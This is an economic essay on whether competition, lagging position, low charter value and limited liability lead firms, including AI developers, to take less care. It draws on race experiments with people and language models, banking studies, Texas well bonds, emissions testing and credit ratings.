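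### An experiment with safe and unsafe moves

Results from laboratory contests generally fit the theory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner gets a larger share of the reward. The size of the effect varies with the rules, gender and whether someone won or lost earlier contests.

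Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online to play companies in a two-player technology race. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also earned more immediately. Against a Safe rival, it earned 2.4 units while Safe earned 1, and against an Unsafe rival, it earned 2 while Safe earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

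Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Under the 60 percent maximum, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

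In a nine-round race under that maximum, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each, and two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 27 each. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a rival who always chooses Safe can expect about 49, which is less than the 59 from always choosing Safe. But a player who chooses Unsafe only once against that rival wins the race by half a step, with only a 7 percent chance of a setback, and can expect about 103. Each player is therefore tempted to take slightly more risk than the other.

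The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. They chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time from the second round onwards.

### What predicted the unsafe moves

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting data, and both failed. They expected less Unsafe play under the 90 percent maximum than under the 60 percent one, but the rate was about 56 percent in both groups. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles before the race, to predict Unsafe play, and it did not.

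The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that people did not behave as their original model had predicted. Its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that adjust for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. In the 10 percent group, 69 percent of members came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

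Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns and found that, in their main regressions, the rival's last move was the strongest predictor of a player's next one. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high after a rival's Unsafe move. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, this means choosing it about two-thirds of the time.

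Even this result depends on the method. In the registered analysis, which allows each pair to have its own general level of Unsafe play, the link with the rival's last move is about half as strong and just misses statistical significance, while the player's own last move matters more. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

The evidence on position is weaker still. Two regressions let the effect of position vary with the players' last moves, differing only in whether they account for the player's first move. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often in both regressions, but the link was statistically significant in only one, and only narrowly (p = 0.048). By the significant estimate, a player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it about 57 percent of the time when one full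 step behind.

After a player's own Unsafe move, the effect of position reversed, and players who were ahead became more likely to choose Unsafe again. In simpler regressions that estimate a single effect of position, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play, but neither estimate is statistically significant at the usual level.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by both original researchers, found that race winners had chosen Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points. The rules guarantee that winners choose Unsafe more often, because extra steps come only from Unsafe moves. The difference is therefore not evidence against the idea that falling behind causes risk-taking.

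The same rule makes the effect of position hard to measure at any point in the race. The player who is ahead is always the one who has chosen Unsafe more often so far, and players who prefer it will probably choose it again. That preference could hide a real tendency to gamble when behind. A better test would give some players a random head start.

The experiment shows that people often choose a fast, risky move even when they may lose everything they have earned, and it suggests that they respond to a rival who does so. Despite the paper's title, it does not establish that falling behind drives unsafe development. That link is a hypothesis suggested by the data, which a new experiment could test.

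Two features of the game also limit what we can infer from it about AI companies. A setback hurts only the player who took the risk, so playing Unsafe is closer to gambling one's own money than to endangering strangers. Losing also protects a player from setbacks. Under the 90 percent maximum, a player who starts Safe and then plays Unsafe against a rival who is always Unsafe finishes half a step behind and keeps about 17 units in a nine-round race, while a player who ties with that rival by always choosing Unsafe can expect about 7. An AI developer that falls behind has no such protection, since its model can cause an accident even if a rival's model is better.

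### Language models in the same race

Every race in the human experiment had two players, so it cannot show what happens when a third or fourth company joins. Pham and colleagues had language models play the game, including a version with three to five companies.

In the first five rounds of the two-player version, the seven models' rates of Unsafe play ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time, and people chose it 56 percent of the time. Individual people varied much more than repeated runs of any one model did.

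Pham and colleagues also examined which facts about the race best predicted each player's next move. For people, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight and the gap between the players for 14 percent, although the predictions were only slightly better than guessing. For GPT-5-nano, the gap accounted for 44 percent and the rival's last move for 4 percent. The models did not all respond to being behind in the same way.

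Only two small OpenAI models played the larger races. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe.

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less careful as the number of companies grew. Each figure comes from only 30 races, and adding companies changes more than the amount of competition. It also lengthens the instructions and shrinks each company's share of a fixed benefit each round. When everyone plays Safe, each company earns 1 unit with two companies but loses 0.2 with five. Pham and colleagues therefore do not attribute the differences to the number of companies.

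In these races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was alone in last place and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. This matches the idea that companies gamble more when they are behind. But when the instructions described the company's executive as a strong risk-taker, the pattern reversed, and GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time in last place and 63 percent in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect that this happened because, under the rules, Unsafe moves put a company ahead. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices under any description of the executive.

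It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate check by Pham and colleagues, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but could update the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Changing the instructions to describe the executive as most risk-seeking instead of most cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. These races are better evidence about how models respond to instructions than about how companies respond to rivals.

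### Gambles that endanger nobody

The strongest reason to doubt that laggards will neglect safety is that they can gamble in other ways. In Cabral's race, the laggard tries a different research path. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the laggard is more likely to choose a riskier path to innovation than a safer one that takes the same average effort. An AI laggard can try a new model architecture, sell below cost or specialise in a market the leader neglects.

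Skipping safety tests is also a different kind of gamble from trying a new architecture. Skipping tests saves a fairly predictable amount of time, while a new architecture might produce a much better model or a much worse one. A firm that is far behind needs the large improvement that a new architecture might bring.

The difference shows in the earlier example, where the leader scores 100 and only first place is rewarded. Skipping the tests adds 2 points to the laggard's score, roughly eight weeks of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured. The new design still lowers the laggard's average score by 2 points and raises the standard deviation from 3 to 15.

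| Laggard's choice | Chance of winning, 10 points behind | Chance of winning, 1 point behind |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional plan, full tests | 0.04% | 37% |
| Conventional plan, tests skipped | 0.4% | 63% |
| New design, full tests | 21% | 42% |
| New design, tests skipped | 25% | 47% |

A firm 10 points behind gains almost nothing by skipping tests alone, while a firm 1 point behind gains more from skipping tests than from the new design. With these numbers, the two gambles are equally good at a gap of 3 points. A firm can also take both. Once it has bet on the new design, skipping tests adds only 4 or 5 percentage points, compared with 26 for the firm 1 point behind on the conventional plan. Other gambles therefore reduce the temptation to neglect safety but do not remove it.

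The table leaves out what a firm gives up to take each gamble. A new architecture takes scarce researchers, computing power and months of work. Selling below cost uses up money from the first day, and specialising may mean giving up the largest prize. The safety gamble, skipping tests, saves money and takes effect at once. It is therefore easier to take when a few weeks could change a firm's position, when the firm is short of money or time for a technical bet, and when most of the harm would fall on other people. More of the harm falls on others if the firm has too few assets to pay for the damage. The firm has much more to lose from skipping tests if customers demand evidence of testing or if one accident could end the business.

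Most entrants are too far behind for eight weeks to put them in the lead. On Epoch AI's scale, every entrant in the earlier table except Anthropic was at least 5 points behind in August 2026. But firms that are behind also compete with each other for smaller prizes, such as having the best open-weight model or the best low-priced model, and there the nearest rival may be only a point or two away. If position in the race makes firms careless, the firms that test for the least time should be those nearly level with a rival, whether they are old or new and whichever prize they are competing for.

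## Why firms with little to lose take less care

If two firms are equally far behind the leader, the one with less to lose from an accident may take less care. An established company puts a profitable business at risk, while a start-up may have little to lose beyond its investors' money. Economists have studied how a firm's care depends on the future profits it would lose if it failed, and on whether it could pay for the harm it causes.

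### Future profits as a reason for care

A bank's charter value, named after its licence to operate and also called franchise value, is the future profits it would lose if it failed. The same idea applies to other firms. Suppose a risky practice adds 30 to this year's profit but carries a 5 percent chance of ruin. If the firm's future profits are worth 1,000 today, the expected loss is 50, so the firm refuses. If new competitors cut those future profits to 400, the expected loss falls to 20 and the firm accepts, as it would at any value below 600.

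But new competitors may also reduce the gain from the risky practice. If they cut both amounts by 60 percent, the practice adds only 12, which is less than its average cost of 20, so the firm still refuses. The argument works only if competition reduces future profits by more than it reduces the gain from the practice.

There is good reason to expect banks with little to lose to take less care. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) models banks that compete for insured deposits by offering higher interest. In the model, a bank lends prudently as long as the extra profit from a year of gambling is less than the chance of failure multiplied by the future profits the bank would lose if it failed.

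Suppose a bank has $100 million in deposits. Safe loans return 8 percent. Risky loans return 11 percent nine times in ten and lose 20 percent the rest of the time, so their average return is slightly lower. If the risky loans succeed, the owners keep the profit. If they fail, the deposit insurer pays the depositors and the regulator closes the bank. Each year of delay reduces the value the owners place on a profit by 10 percent.

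| Interest paid to depositors | Yearly profit from safe loans | Extra profit expected from a year of risky loans | Future profits lost, on average, by gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $4 million | $2.3 million | $3.6 million |
| 6% | $2 million | $2.5 million | $1.8 million |

When competition pushes the deposit rate from 4 to 6 percent, the bank's future profits halve, but the reward for making risky loans rises slightly because the insurer bears the loss if they fail. The bank switches to risky loans once the rate passes 5.3 percent.

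Hellmann and colleagues find that the obvious remedy, making owners put more of their own money at risk, can make a bank more willing to gamble. Having more money at stake discourages gambling, but capital is expensive to hold, so a bank that must hold more of it expects lower profits in every future year. If the owners are patient enough, the loss of future profits outweighs the effect of having more money at stake.

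### What happened to banks when competition increased

American banking seemed to follow this pattern in the 1980s. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) hypothesized that greater competition had lowered charter values, which led banks to hold riskier assets and less capital. This would explain why deposit insurance ran into trouble after working well for most of fifty years. In the working-paper version, Keeley tested the hypothesis on 85 large banking firms between 1970 and 1986. Keeley found that banks with more market power held more capital and paid less to borrow from large, uninsured depositors, who evidently thought them safer.

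Cause and effect are hard to separate in such data. Keeley inferred market power from how far a bank's market value exceeded its book value. Investors also mark down a bank when they suspect its loans are bad, so risk could have lowered the measured charter value.

The savings and loan crisis is a weaker test, although people often cite it. Savings and loan associations took deposits and mostly financed homes. The United States abolished its limits on deposit interest shortly before the crisis. Hellmann and colleagues give estimated losses from the crisis of $180 billion, or 3.2 percent of national output. But high interest rates had already made many of these lenders insolvent, because their old fixed-rate mortgages earned less than their deposits cost. Regulators let many of them stay open, and Congress gave them more freedom to choose investments. An insolvent lender with insured deposits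 has nothing left to lose and may gamble even without competitors. The mechanism in Hellmann and colleagues' model is different, because there the regulator closes every insolvent bank immediately.

A better test would change how easily new banks can enter a town while holding everything else constant. Comparing towns that have many banks with towns that have few would not isolate the effect of competition, because an economic boom both attracts new banks and increases lending, as Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explains. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) uses a nineteenth-century law that comes close to this test. Anyone founding a national bank in a town of more than 6,000 people had to raise twice the capital required in a smaller town. When a census put a town's population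 above 6,000, new banks there had to raise more capital, but the rules for existing banks stayed the same.

In the 2019 draft of the study, Carlson and colleagues compare existing banks in towns just above and just below the line. Over the following decade, towns above it gained 0.25 to 0.3 fewer new national banks on average, which is a substantial difference because most towns had only one or two. Existing banks in those towns expanded their lending by 13 to 15 percentage points less than banks in towns below the line, held more capital for their size and were about 5 percentage points less likely to fail. Only about 4 percent of banks failed overall, so the direction of that last result is more believable than its exact size.

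These banks had no deposit insurance and no central bank to rescue them, so easier entry can encourage risk-taking even without government protection. Existing banks also reacted in towns where the number of banks never changed, starting soon after the census came out, so the threat of new competitors was apparently enough to change their behavior.

This is good evidence for the general effect, because the same kind of established bank took more risk when others could enter more easily. It is less certain that charter value explains the effect, because Carlson and colleagues suggest that banks may also have lent more to protect their market share and discourage newcomers. Their study doesn't compare entrants with incumbents, so it provides little evidence about the entrant effect. The extra lending also had benefits, since towns with easier entry had higher farm output per person.

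### Cases where competition makes banks safer

Some economists expect the opposite result. Boyd and De Nicoló argued in 2005 that competition between banks lowers the interest businesses pay on loans. A business that owes less interest keeps more of the profit from a safe project, so it has less reason to choose a risky one. More borrowers then repay their loans.

Martinez-Miera and Repullo pointed out in 2010 that cheaper loans also leave a bank with less income to cover defaults. Suppose a bank makes 100 loans of $1,000, pays depositors 4 percent and loses half of any loan that goes bad. If it charges 12 percent interest, it expects six defaults and makes a loss only if there are at least thirteen. If it charges 8 percent, it expects only four defaults but makes a loss if there are at least seven. The bank may therefore be more fragile at the lower rate, even though its borrowers are less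 likely to default.

With the two effects combined, the risk of bank failure follows a U-shaped curve as competition increases. In a market with very few banks, new competitors make failure less likely because safer borrowing outweighs thinner margins. Once the market is competitive enough, thinner margins matter more, and further entry makes failure more likely.

The evidence, like the theory, is divided. Carlson and colleagues cite work finding that American banking became safer after states let banks open more branches, and other work finding that easier entry across state lines increased risk. They also cite a study of the 1930s in which competition from a large, diversified entrant made local banks either more efficient or more likely to close. That entrant was stronger than the incumbents, so new competitors aren't always short of money.

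Zigraiova and Havranek combined 598 estimates from 31 studies in a 2016 meta-analysis and found little overall relationship between bank competition and stability. The average stayed close to zero after they corrected for journals' preference for striking results. The estimates varied with how researchers defined competition and stability, so the near-zero average may hide real effects in different directions. Still, the meta-analysis rules out treating Keeley's result as a general law of banking.

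For AI, the data support the opposing case better than the theory does. Boyd and De Nicoló's mechanism depends on borrowers taking less risk when loan rates fall, and AI developers have no obvious equivalent to those borrowers. A lower price for a model doesn't give its users a reason to behave more safely. But the results are mixed even for banks, where economists have studied the question most, and this counts against assuming that a fall in future profits always leads to more risk.

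### When a firm cannot pay for the damage

The second version of the argument would hold even for a firm with no competitors. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) starts from the fact that nobody can pay more than they own. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if they had caused only $30,000 of harm. Lawyers call a person or firm in this position judgment-proof.

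Suppose an accident would cause $10 billion of harm, and a $50 million precaution would lower its probability from 2 percent to 1 percent. The precaution would prevent $100 million of harm on average, so it is worth buying. A firm that can pay the whole $10 billion would buy it, because doing so would save the firm $100 million on average. A firm with $1 billion in assets can lose only $1 billion, so the precaution would save it only $10 million on average. That firm would not buy the precaution, because it costs more than the firm would save.

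If the law makes a firm pay for any accident it causes, this precaution is worthwhile for firms with more than $5 billion in assets. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care. Taking the precaution then removes the firm's whole expected payment of 2 percent of its assets, so the threshold falls to $2.5 billion. Shavell proves more generally that the incentive to take care is stronger under negligence, although it is still inadequate if a firm has few enough assets.

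Limited assets also affect which firms enter a dangerous business. Suppose the business earns $100 million before the cost of precautions and accidents. A firm able to pay for any accident in full would spend $50 million on the precaution and still expect $100 million in damages, so it would stay out. The firm with $1 billion would skip the precaution, expect to lose $20 million to accidents, and enter for an expected profit of $80 million. Through this selection effect, the business attracts the firms least able to pay for its accidents.

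Voluntary insurance does not solve the problem. Full cover at a fair price would cost the smaller firm $100 million even after it had bought the precaution, while the firm expects to lose only $20 million if it buys neither. Most of the premium would protect other people. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require minimum assets, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) notes that either rule may exclude some small firms that ought to operate. Insurance also improves care only when the insurer can observe how careful the firm is. Otherwise the firm may take less care because the insurer will pay.

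Having few assets can occasionally make a firm too careful. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006), in *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?*, point out that money a firm spends on precautions cannot later go to victims, so victims bear part of the cost. In the example, this reduces the precaution's real cost to the firm only from $50 million to $49.5 million, because an accident is unlikely. The effect would be larger for a firm that expected frequent accidents.

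Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest also suggest that a firm that cannot pay for all the harm it causes may favour precautions that make accidents rarer over those that make them less harmful. The firm with $1 billion gains nothing in court from limiting a $10 billion harm to $5 billion, since it loses everything either way. An AI developer in this position might test a model before release but neglect ways to shut it down quickly or to limit how many people can use it at first.

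### Making Texas oil producers cover their damage

Oil and gas wells need plugging when production ends, or they can pollute groundwater and leak methane. A producer that goes bankrupt can leave the state to pay for the plugging. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring producers to provide financial cover for such costs, usually through a bond, which guarantees that someone else will pay if the producer does not. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used the change to measure how much bankruptcy protection had affected the industry.

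The requirement took effect in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only when it next renewed its yearly licence. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when the rule would start to apply to them. Boomhower's online appendix gives the share of producers that left the industry, by size group. The years below run from March to February.

| Size of firm | Left in 2001–02 | Left in 2002–03 |
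|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

In the three years before 2001–02, only about 10 percent of the smallest firms left each year, so some probably left early because they knew the rule was coming. Among the firms that stayed, all but the largest fifth cut their output by about 5 percent when the rule began to apply to them.

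The requirement helped the environment. According to Boomhower, firms leaving the industry had abandoned a total of about 16 unplugged wells a month before it, and abandoned about 3 a month afterwards. The rate at which producers broke state rules fell by about 23 percent. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that small drillers broke water-protection rules less often, while large drillers' record barely changed. Some small firms improved, but those with the worst records left the industry, and most of their production moved to larger firms with better records.

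The Texas bond rule is the strongest evidence in either industry that firms take less care when someone else will pay, because the rule changed who paid. The bonds reduced pollution. Texas also ended up with fewer producers, so someone could easily credit the improvement to weaker competition. But if the state had only limited the number of producers, those that remained could still have abandoned their wells.

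Large firms can add to this risk by selling old oil and gas wells to small firms that will never pay to plug them. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Idle wells that large firms had sold to small ones were about 9 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later than those they had kept. Such sales can also have a legitimate reason, since small buyers can sometimes run an old well more cheaply.

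A bond that is too small only partly solves the problem. Texas producers that bond each well separately now post $2 per foot of depth, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*, while plugging costs about $16 per foot on average. For a 5,000-foot well, the bond covers $10,000 of an $80,000 plugging job.

### Why Google kept its chatbot private

Google had a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, worked on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation that the company announced in May 2021, and they wanted the public to use the technology. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives refused several times, saying at least once that the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness.

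OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. Two weeks later, CNBC reported that Google's leaders had told staff why the company had no similar product on sale. They said wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's, so Google had to move more cautiously.

The contrast between Google and OpenAI is close to a textbook account of charter value. Google earned more than $160 billion from search and related advertising in 2022, and this income depended on people trusting its answers. If a chatbot that gave false answers had driven away even 1 percent of that income, Google would have lost more than $1.6 billion a year. OpenAI had a far smaller business to endanger.

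But executives have reasons to describe a product delay as caution. Google could have held LaMDA back solely because a chatbot that answers questions directly might reduce clicks on search advertisements, and because each answer cost more to produce than a page of search results. A valuable business also doesn't guarantee a cautious launch. Meta had a large advertising business to protect, but it released a scientific language model called Galactica two weeks before ChatGPT. It withdrew the public demonstration after three days, when users showed that the model produced convincing nonsense.

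Charter value encourages care only while an accident threatens the business more than a rival does. For the firm with future profits worth 1,000, an early launch that carries a 5 percent chance of ruin costs 50 on average. If waiting carries a 10 percent chance that a rival takes the whole business, it costs 100 on average. In that case, having more to lose gives the firm more reason to launch early, which may help explain why Google hurried after ChatGPT appeared.

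### Character.AI and the cost of launching

Shazeer and De Freitas left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or companions. It opened to the public in September 2022. Shazeer later said large companies faced too much risk to their brands to launch anything fun.

This case is unusually close to a fair comparison because the same people wanted to release a similar technology from two companies. Only the company with little to lose allowed it. The founders' willingness to take the risk cannot explain the difference, since they had it at Google too, but it helps explain who started the new company. As the selection effect predicts, they held their view of the technology before they had a start-up's rivals or investors to worry about, and they left because their employer did not share it.

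The harm that followed was the kind a search company might well have feared. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, arguing that the product was dangerous to children and had contributed to his death. Other families filed similar suits. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

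Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms they did not disclose. No court decided whether the product had caused the deaths and injuries.

Character.AI's founders and early investors had already profited by the time of the first of these lawsuits. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology, hired the founders back and provided money to buy out the investors. The possibility of a lawsuit years later gives decision-makers little reason to take care if they can collect their reward first. As with the oil wells, a small company took a risk that a large one had declined, and the large one later obtained much of the value. There is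 no public evidence that Google planned this, and the families also sued Google, so they could seek compensation from the wealthier company.

A firm's lack of money cannot fully explain such harms, either. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old California boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, making similar claims about ChatGPT. Investors already valued OpenAI at hundreds of billions of dollars.

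### Developers worth hundreds of billions

The owners of a company can lose the full value of their shares, including the future profits built into the price. A developer worth $500 billion therefore has a lot to lose, even if it has little cash and has never made a profit, and it is no longer judgment-proof for most accidents. The table shows how much a developer would pay for a precaution that lowers the probability of an accident by one percentage point, if the law made it pay for as much of the harm as it could afford.

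| Value of the developer | For a $10 billion harm | For a $5 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $20 billion | $100 million | $200 million |
| $500 billion | $100 million | $5 billion |
| Average harm the precaution prevents | $100 million | $50 billion |

Developers worth $20 billion and $500 billion have an equally strong reason to prevent the $10 billion accident, and both would buy the $50 million precaution. But even the largest developer would spend only a tenth of what a precaution against the $5 trillion catastrophe is worth to everyone. No company could pay for a disaster on that scale and no insurer could cover it, so bonds and compulsory insurance could not work for catastrophes as they did for Texas wells.

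The figures also depend on victims being able to prove their case. Suppose a criminal uses a model to cause $10 billion of damage, and there is only a one-in-five chance that a court will hold the developer responsible. The $50 million precaution then saves a rich developer $20 million on average, so a rich developer has no more financial reason to buy it than a poor one. Developers may be especially hard to hold responsible when someone else has altered their open-weight models.

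High valuations may not make developers patient. A new developer's value rests mostly on the profits it expects to earn if it stays near the frontier, and it can lose those profits by falling behind as well as by causing an accident. Hellmann and colleagues note that banks enter a market only if they expect to earn back the cost of entering. By the same reasoning, an entrant that spends billions on training must expect large future profits, so its charter value should be high at the start. If those profits don't appear, the training money is gone and the firm has much less to protect, whether or not it is still new.

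Lack of assets therefore gives entrants less reason than incumbents to take care mainly when it comes to mid-sized accidents, which an incumbent could pay for but an entrant couldn't. Even there, the difference depends on who owns the entrant. Alibaba was new to frontier AI in 2023 but had a large business to lose, while an independent start-up may have only its latest round of funding. The gap exists from the entrant's first day, however many rivals it has, so more competitors widen it only if they leave the entrant poorer.

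## When customers reward the less strict supplier

A firm with a valuable business to protect may still take less care if its customers prefer this. Drivers want their cars to pass an emissions test, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage does the testing. A garage in this market therefore puts its future profits at risk by being strict.

When there are more suppliers, customers can find a lenient one more easily, even if no supplier changes its behaviour. If 30 percent of garages are lenient, a driver who can try only one has a 30 percent chance of finding a lenient garage. The chance rises to 66 percent for a driver who can try three and 83 percent for one who can try five. Once drivers start switching, the strict garages lose business and have to decide whether to become lenient too.

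### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages to run emissions tests and sets the price at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't compete by charging less, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010.

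Garages earn much more from repairs than from tests, and drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the next year. Service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost about $2,200 a year, and a garage typically kept half of that as gross profit. Suppose passing a dirty Jeep costs the garage an average of $100 in penalties. If failing it carries a 5 percent chance of losing the $1,100 a year in gross profit, failing it costs the garage $55 on average, so the garage fails the car. If nearby rivals raise that chance to 15 percent, the average cost rises to $165, and the garage is better off passing it.

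Ninety-three percent of cars passed. After accounting for the area and each car's make, model, age and mileage, Bennett and colleagues found that each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by an average of 0.09 percentage points, or about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth rival.

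Garages with more competitors nearby probably passed more cars to keep customers, rather than for innocent reasons such as having more time for repairs. Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages, did not rise either.

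The best evidence of cheating is that competition raised pass rates more for cars that were easier to cheat on. Cars built since 1996 monitor themselves and store a code when they detect a fault. A mechanic can erase the codes just before a test, but this also resets the car's self-checks, which then take many miles of driving to finish. The rules allowed two unfinished checks for cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one for newer cars, so erasing the codes was less likely to work on the newer cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

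Both incumbents and entrants passed more cars when they had more rivals, but the effect was about four times as large for entrants (garages in their first year of testing). The table compares pass rates with those of an incumbent that has no rival nearby. It uses Bennett and colleagues' estimates, which assume that each additional rival has the same effect.

| Rivals within 0.2 miles | Incumbent, percentage points | Entrant, percentage points |
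|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.96 |
| 2 | +0.15 | −0.37 |
| 4 | +0.29 | +0.22 |
| 6 | +0.44 | +0.80 |

Bennett and colleagues estimate that entrants were stricter than incumbents unless they had at least five rivals nearby, and only about 6 percent of garages had that many. They nonetheless conclude that entrants lead a "race to the bottom". A new garage has a strong reason to please customers, since 40 percent of entrants closed within a year and another 34 percent in their second. It is also less likely to survive a fine or a suspended licence, which may be why entrants were stricter where they had no competitors.

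This is some of the clearest evidence for the entrant effect, because the difference between entrants and incumbents changed with the number of rivals. Selection could still explain part of it. The main comparison is between garages in different places, and owners willing to cheat may have been more likely to open where there were more rivals.

### Credit ratings as Fitch grew

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. The company that issues a bond pays for the rating, and a high rating lets it borrow more cheaply. Investors use the rating for free and lose money if it is too high.

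Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated credit rating. Their smaller rival, Fitch, issued fewer than a tenth of bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch was not a new firm, having been founded in 1913. It grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this variation in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* to study how Moody's and S&P responded.

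The incumbents' ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time and accounted for their finances, the figure fell to about one in nine and was only weakly statistically significant.

The ratings also became less informative. In one analysis, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade in industries and years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high. Defaults had not become harder to foresee, since companies' accounts predicted them no worse when Fitch's share was high.

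Fitch was a little more lenient than the incumbents, rating the same bonds about 0.2 steps higher on average. But the study mainly shows established firms lowering their standards, which is the general effect.

It is less clear that they did so to please customers. A company could not escape a strict rating by going to Fitch, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every American corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid them. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a reputation for accuracy, an explanation similar to the charter-value argument about banks. Customer pressure probably mattered too, since ratings rose most for heavily indebted companies, which had the most to gain from a better rating.

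Economists have also questioned whether Fitch's growth caused the higher ratings, because something else about an industry could have raised both its ratings and Fitch's share. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the link with this problem in mind. It compared the idea that competition inflates ratings with the view that agencies will not sacrifice their reputations.

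Incumbent agencies that rate governments don't always follow a lenient rival. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that between 2000 and 2016, S&P and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. The incumbents became stricter in the second case even though DBRS itself seems to have been relatively lenient.

### Mortgages where new lenders arrived

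Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders greatly expanded subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak or short credit histories. In *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009) used more than 50 million loan applications from 2000 to 2006 to see what happened when new lenders entered a metropolitan area.

Incumbent subprime lenders denied about 1.5 percentage points fewer of their applicants when entrants' share of subprime applications was 10 percentage points higher. Their average denial rate was about 51 percent. The effect was much smaller among prime lenders, whose customers had better credit, and Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found no clear effect when they combined all lenders.

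Entrants appear to have been less strict from the start, since they denied an average of 47 percent of subprime applicants. But this is a simple average, and their applicants may have been better risks. The entrants were new only to the area, and many were large institutions with cheaper funding than the incumbents, so a shortage of money doesn't explain their behaviour.

A lender that approves a bad loan normally loses money when the borrower stops paying. Many lenders avoided this by selling their loans to investors, who took the loss instead, while the borrower got a house and the lender got a fee. Lenders denied a smaller share of applications in areas where they sold a larger share of their loans within a year.

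The decline in standards is better established than the role of new lenders in causing it. The 2008 version of the study reported that large new lenders had triggered the decline among incumbent banks. The version published in 2012 instead emphasised growing demand for credit and included conditions on the lenders' side as controls. Lenders may also have entered places where they expected standards to fall anyway.

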